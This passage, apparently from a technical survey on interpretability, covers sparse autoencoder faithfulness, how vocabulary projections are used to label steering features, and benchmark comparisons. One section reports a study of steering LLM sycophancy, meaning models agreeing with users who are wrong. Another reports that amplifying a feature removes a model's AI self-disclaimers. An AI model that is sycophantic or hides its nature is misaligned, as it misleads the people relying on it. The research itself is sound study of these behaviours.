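If C is the covariance of the activations and J is the Jacobian before rescaling, step 2 finds the eigenvectors of C^½ E[JᵀJ] C^½. Suppose direction A has a standard deviation of 10 and moves the next layer by 0.01 per unit, while direction B has a standard deviation of 1 and moves it by 2 per unit. PCA ranks A first because A has the larger variance. The new basis ranks B first because a typical change along B moves the next layer by 2, compared with 0.1 for A. Like the averaged Fisher metric, the average of JᵀJ keeps effects that have opposite signs in different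 contexts.

The method worked fairly well on small models. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 middle-layer PCA features that seemed irrelevant to later layers, but only 3 in the new basis. In networks trained to classify small photographs, the new basis concentrated the difference between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, whereas PCA spread it over several. Setting the coordinate along that direction to its average for the correct category raised one network's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is consistent with the network using it to separate the two groups.

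The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was not particularly interpretable, and PCA directions looked much the same. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions across an attention or MLP layer in either basis before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage over PCA. On TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, the new basis consistently needed fewer interactions than PCA, but its features were no easier to interpret.

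Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions. If so, no basis can give each feature its own direction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids that limit by training large dictionaries on the inputs and outputs of MLPs, with an added penalty that favours few interactions between them.

### Whether individual features become more faithful

An SAE's ability to preserve the model's output is weak evidence about its individual features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. They preserved the model's output about as well as fully trained SAEs, measured by KL divergence and prediction loss. In one comparison they explained at most 43 per cent of the activation variance, while the trained SAE explained 81 per cent. Yet their best score on a causal editing test was 0.49, close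 to the trained SAE's 0.53.

An SAE can also match the model's output better on average but preserve a particular behaviour less well. Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve what linear probes can read from the activations. On web text, their output KL was 1 to 3 per cent lower than that of standard SAEs with the same starting weights. But when choosing between Mary and John, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs' reconstructions than with the standard ones, in all three pairs tested.

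Lower prediction loss can mean that a reconstruction is less faithful. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each token by multiplying each layer's activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then trains one SAE on the chosen activations. With 64 active features, inserting the reconstructions in Llama 3.2 1B lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, whereas a TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. A faithful reconstruction should reproduce the model's mistakes too, so a lower loss than the original model's is not a sign of faithfulness. The method also uses the true next token to choose which layer to alter, both in training and in this test. This gives the altered model information about the answer that the original lacks, which could explain part of the improvement.

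Lee and Heimersheim tested single features by pushing GPT-2 small's activations the same distance along directions from each of Braun and colleagues' three kinds of SAE. Features from the pure KL version changed the output least. Features from the version that also matches later activations had less effect than standard features for small pushes, and the difference shrank for larger ones. The test used only features that were inactive in the given text, and it measured how much the output changed, not whether it changed as the feature's meaning would predict. The results therefore don't show that end-to-end features are less faithful, but they also don't support the idea that training on the output finds the directions the model is most sensitive to.

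*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports a more favourable result for a different method, which uses gradients in the SAE's activation function. At the same dictionary size and sparsity, its SAEs preserved the model's output better, and steering with their features raised the probability of the associated words more consistently. Using the output during training can improve features for steering, but a feature that reliably promotes certain words may not be one the model uses to reason.

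Interpretability scores are also inconclusive. Braun and colleagues scored features by having one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description when it would be active. Features from the version that matches later activations scored at least as well as standard ones. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs often get similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

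The most relevant comparison uses RAVEL, which tests whether changing selected features alters one fact, such as a city's location, without altering related facts, such as the language spoken there. Karvonen found that fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL and several other tests than SAEs trained on squared error, despite similar prediction losses. Short fine-tuning improved RAVEL scores for SAEs with a sparsity penalty but lowered them for TopK SAEs.

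Karvonen suggests that end-to-end features might be faithful to computations too entangled to score well on such tests. The tests are also imperfect, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that some scores in the same suite fall as an SAE trains. For now, training against the output is worthwhile when a reconstruction has to replace the original activation, for instance when tracing a computation through several layers. It doesn't yet justify more trust in what any single feature appears to represent.

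## Choosing steering features by the words they promote

A sparse autoencoder for one layer can contain tens of thousands of features, so people need labels to choose which ones to steer with. Most published labels describe the texts that activate a feature. A feature can also be labelled with the words it promotes, which are found by projecting it through the unembedding. This takes one matrix product. If the label is right, steering with the feature should make those words more likely, which is easy to test.

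### From a decoder direction to a list of words

Steering with a feature adds its decoder direction v to the residual stream. Applying the logit lens to v gives each token a score:

w = W_U · norm(v)

v promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Because v is a weight vector, computing the scores requires no input text. Normalization divides out v's length, so the list is the same whether the steering is weak or strong. Like any direct projection, the list also leaves out how the later layers respond.

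Labels based on activating texts depend on the encoder, and they can differ from labels based on promoted words without either being wrong. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

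### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote each description from one of three kinds of evidence:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the projection.
- TokenChange uses the tokens whose logits change most when the experimenter sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages.

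They tested each description in two ways. For the input-based test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output-based test, they steered with the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

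MaxAct usually did better on the input-based test, while the other two methods did better on the output-based test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence worked best overall. In Gemma 2 2B, it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent on both tests. The best descriptions passed the output-based test about 66 per cent of the time for residual-stream features, but only 45 to 50 per cent of the time for MLP features. Many therefore failed a fairly easy test, in which the judge only had to tell the feature apart from two random ones.

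VocabProj and TokenChange often produced similar descriptions, although only TokenChange intervenes on the model. Projection can therefore replace intervention for labelling features, using less compute. VocabProj did worse in early layers, where more computation lies between the feature and the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features and covered different but compatible aspects for 23 per cent. For another 23 per cent, VocabProj gave a more general concept, and for the remaining 13 per cent the two had no clear relation. They compared only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated descriptions are probably more common among features in general.

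The projected words can even help find inputs for features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62 per cent of such "dead" features in the residual stream and 9 per cent in the MLPs, using prompts built from output-based descriptions and tokens. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of these successes may have had little to do with the words.

### Testing whether the listed words appear

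A feature's projection can give a coherent list of words that the feature doesn't make the model produce. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) develops two scores to identify such features in Gemma 2. Both scores start from the top 20 tokens in the feature's projection.

The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, the experimenter gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplifies the feature strongly. If r is the rank of the best-placed token from the list, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

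P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. In practice, the output score is close to the probability of the most probable word on the feature's list, which favours features that promote a single word. A feature that gave each of its 20 words a probability of 4 per cent would score only about 0.04, even though the words' combined probability would be 80 per cent.

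A layer 8 feature shows why the list of top tokens alone isn't enough to choose a steering feature. Its top tokens are all forms of "primary", and its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a text after the word "primary". Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a direction that records the current token in an early layer can project back to that token, which may explain the list. By contrast, a layer 22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produces coherent sentences about hair.

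Features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were typically in the last third. A few features scored highly on both, but they often promoted a word that would follow their top-listed word in a sentence. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and counted how often the listed words appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text with no filter to 1.1–1.4 with the strictest filter. Some of this gain comes from using the same 20 words for both the output score and the count.

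AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the final score is their harmonic mean. The table shows average scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a supervised method that trains small added matrices.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
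|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the original AxBench result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, whereas the LoRA and prompting averages include the hard concepts. The results support using the filter to choose among features, but they don't show that SAEs can steer towards any given concept nearly as well as LoRA.

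### How much credit the projection deserves

The output score uses the projection to pick a feature's top words and the intervention to test whether the model becomes more likely to produce them. Every feature has 20 top-ranked words, so the score separates good features from bad ones mainly through the intervention.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested a score that doesn't use the projection at all. They amplify a feature and measure how much this changes

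C_k = −(1/k) · Σ log p_i

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. They keep the features with the largest change in either direction, whatever words those features promote. The table gives average AxBench scores for 30 SAEs per model.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
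| Selected by change in C_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The score without a projection did better on all three models, by 41, 37 and 13 per cent on these averages. (The paper's headline figure is 52.5 per cent.) The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The result still suggests that the projection isn't necessary for finding features with a strong effect. But a change in C_k doesn't show what the effect is, so the user still needs a label, which in this experiment came from activating texts.

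Better labels of that kind can also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, steering with these features in Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA's AxBench score.

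Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The procedure therefore improved the choice of features as well as their labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from features that matched some tag well, and someone who needs a particular concept may not find a matching feature.

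The projection is therefore useful mainly because it takes little compute to produce labels that describe outputs. The improvement in steering after filtering comes more from the intervention than from the projection, and better labels based on inputs can also provide part of that improvement.

### Scores based on activations and the effects of interventions

A label or score based only on when a feature is active may not even indicate whether the feature raises or lowers the probability of an answer. As with the birth-year probes, a good predictor can have no causal effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the effect that a linear probe implies with the first-order effect of a specific intervention:

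effect = E[ Δ · ∇F ]

Δ is the change to the activation, and ∇F is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the activation. Computing ∇F takes one backward pass per prompt. Across GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the median size of this effect was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the size implied by the probe's slope.

Guo and colleagues then removed single features and measured the change in the answer's log-probability. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probes in 17 to 35 per cent. The probes scored below 50 per cent partly because they used only the last token. For the many features active only at earlier tokens, they predicted no change, which counted as an error.

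These experiments didn't test the vocabulary projection. It comes from the model's weights, so it can't pick up accidental correlations between a feature and an answer in a set of prompts. Unlike the gradient, though, it omits the responses of the later layers.

The gradient predicted the effects of pushes well up to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most measured effects differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted size. A gradient can therefore help to shortlist features for ablation or gentle steering, but predicting the effects of strong steering still requires running the model at the intended strength.

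### Reading the components of sycophancy

Vocabulary projections can also mislead when the directions come from PCA. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, studied models' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They ran PCA on the differences between activations for 200 pairs of prompts, one ending in the answer the user favoured and the other in the answer the model gave without hearing the user's opinion. The top 100 or 150 components formed a subspace. If z is the part of an activation inside the subspace and r is the rest, then, apart from a correction for the mean, the steered activation is

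h_new = β²z + βr

The models generally gave more honest answers when β was above 1 and agreed with the user more when it was below 1. The rank correlation between β and the rate of honest answers averaged 0.92 across three models and three datasets.

Chen and colleagues projected the first ten components through the unembedding in both directions. One direction promoted words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "false". The other promoted "indeed", "truly" and "correct", along with code tokens such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown", which have no obvious connection to sycophancy.

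The steering formula pushes each coordinate further from zero, although the clear words might suggest that it moves the model from agreement towards reasoning. At β = 1.5, a coordinate of 3 becomes 6.75, and a coordinate of −3 becomes −6.75. An activation on the "indeed" side therefore moves further in that direction, yet the models became more honest as β rose. The word lists don't explain why the models became more honest rather than less, and Chen and colleagues define the method by its measured effect, not by a mechanism.

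Control also required the part of the activation outside the subspace. The correlation fell to −0.21 when they kept only the subspace part, and to 0.18 when they kept only the rest. They suggest that the rest compensates for noise in the subspace, such as the code tokens. But keeping only the subspace discards thousands of dimensions, and at high β some models stopped giving either the honest or the sycophantic answer. The result shows that the model needs the rest to answer, but not that the rest carries information about sycophancy.

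Normalization is another possible explanation. The next layer largely divides out the factor β that both parts share, so the subspace part grows by a factor of β relative to the rest, instead of β². Scaling the rest may therefore just make the intervention weaker. Scaling only the subspace part, by β, would test this.

### What to check before trusting the list

Even a random direction has 20 top-scoring tokens. If its scores across GPT-2's 50,257 tokens follow a normal distribution, the highest will typically be about four standard deviations above the mean. A high top score is weak evidence, so researchers need to compare the list with lists from random directions, as with the tuned lens. If unrelated directions produce the same code tokens or common words, those tokens reveal little about the feature.

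The next check is whether the listed words also activate the feature. If they do, the list may describe what the model has just read, as with "primary", and steering may produce the words that usually come next. A single pass with the feature amplified can reveal this. Looking at all the tokens whose probability rises is better than looking only at the listed ones, because the feature may strongly promote others.

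The user should then generate whole answers at several strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about its identity. Moderate amplification replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Strong amplification removed the disclaimers entirely. Steering a similar feature in the negative direction made Gemma 2 2B switch cleanly to a collective "we". A projected list is the same at every strength, so it can't predict such changes.

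Counting target words isn't enough to judge those answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks for repeated phrases and abnormal length detected no breakdown in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. They recommend also measuring word variety and comparing the results with those from random directions that distort the activation equally. Suppressing three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The damage therefore depended on the directions as well as the size of the change.

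Steering side effects need to be measured separately. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether the overall size of a feature's projection predicts how many later features change when someone steers with it. The rank correlation was 0.39 in Pythia 70M and 0.46 in Llama 3.1 8B, but other statistics were better predictors in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Decoder directions in the Llama SAE vary in length, and Duan didn't equalize them, so a larger projection may partly reflect stronger steering. When Duan chose new Llama features using only projection statistics, those predicted to be clean did not have significantly fewer side effects, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to be messy.

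An unreadable list of promoted words isn't a good reason to reject a feature. Some function vectors steer well even though they project to incoherent words, and a feature that tracks position in a text may have no natural words to promote.
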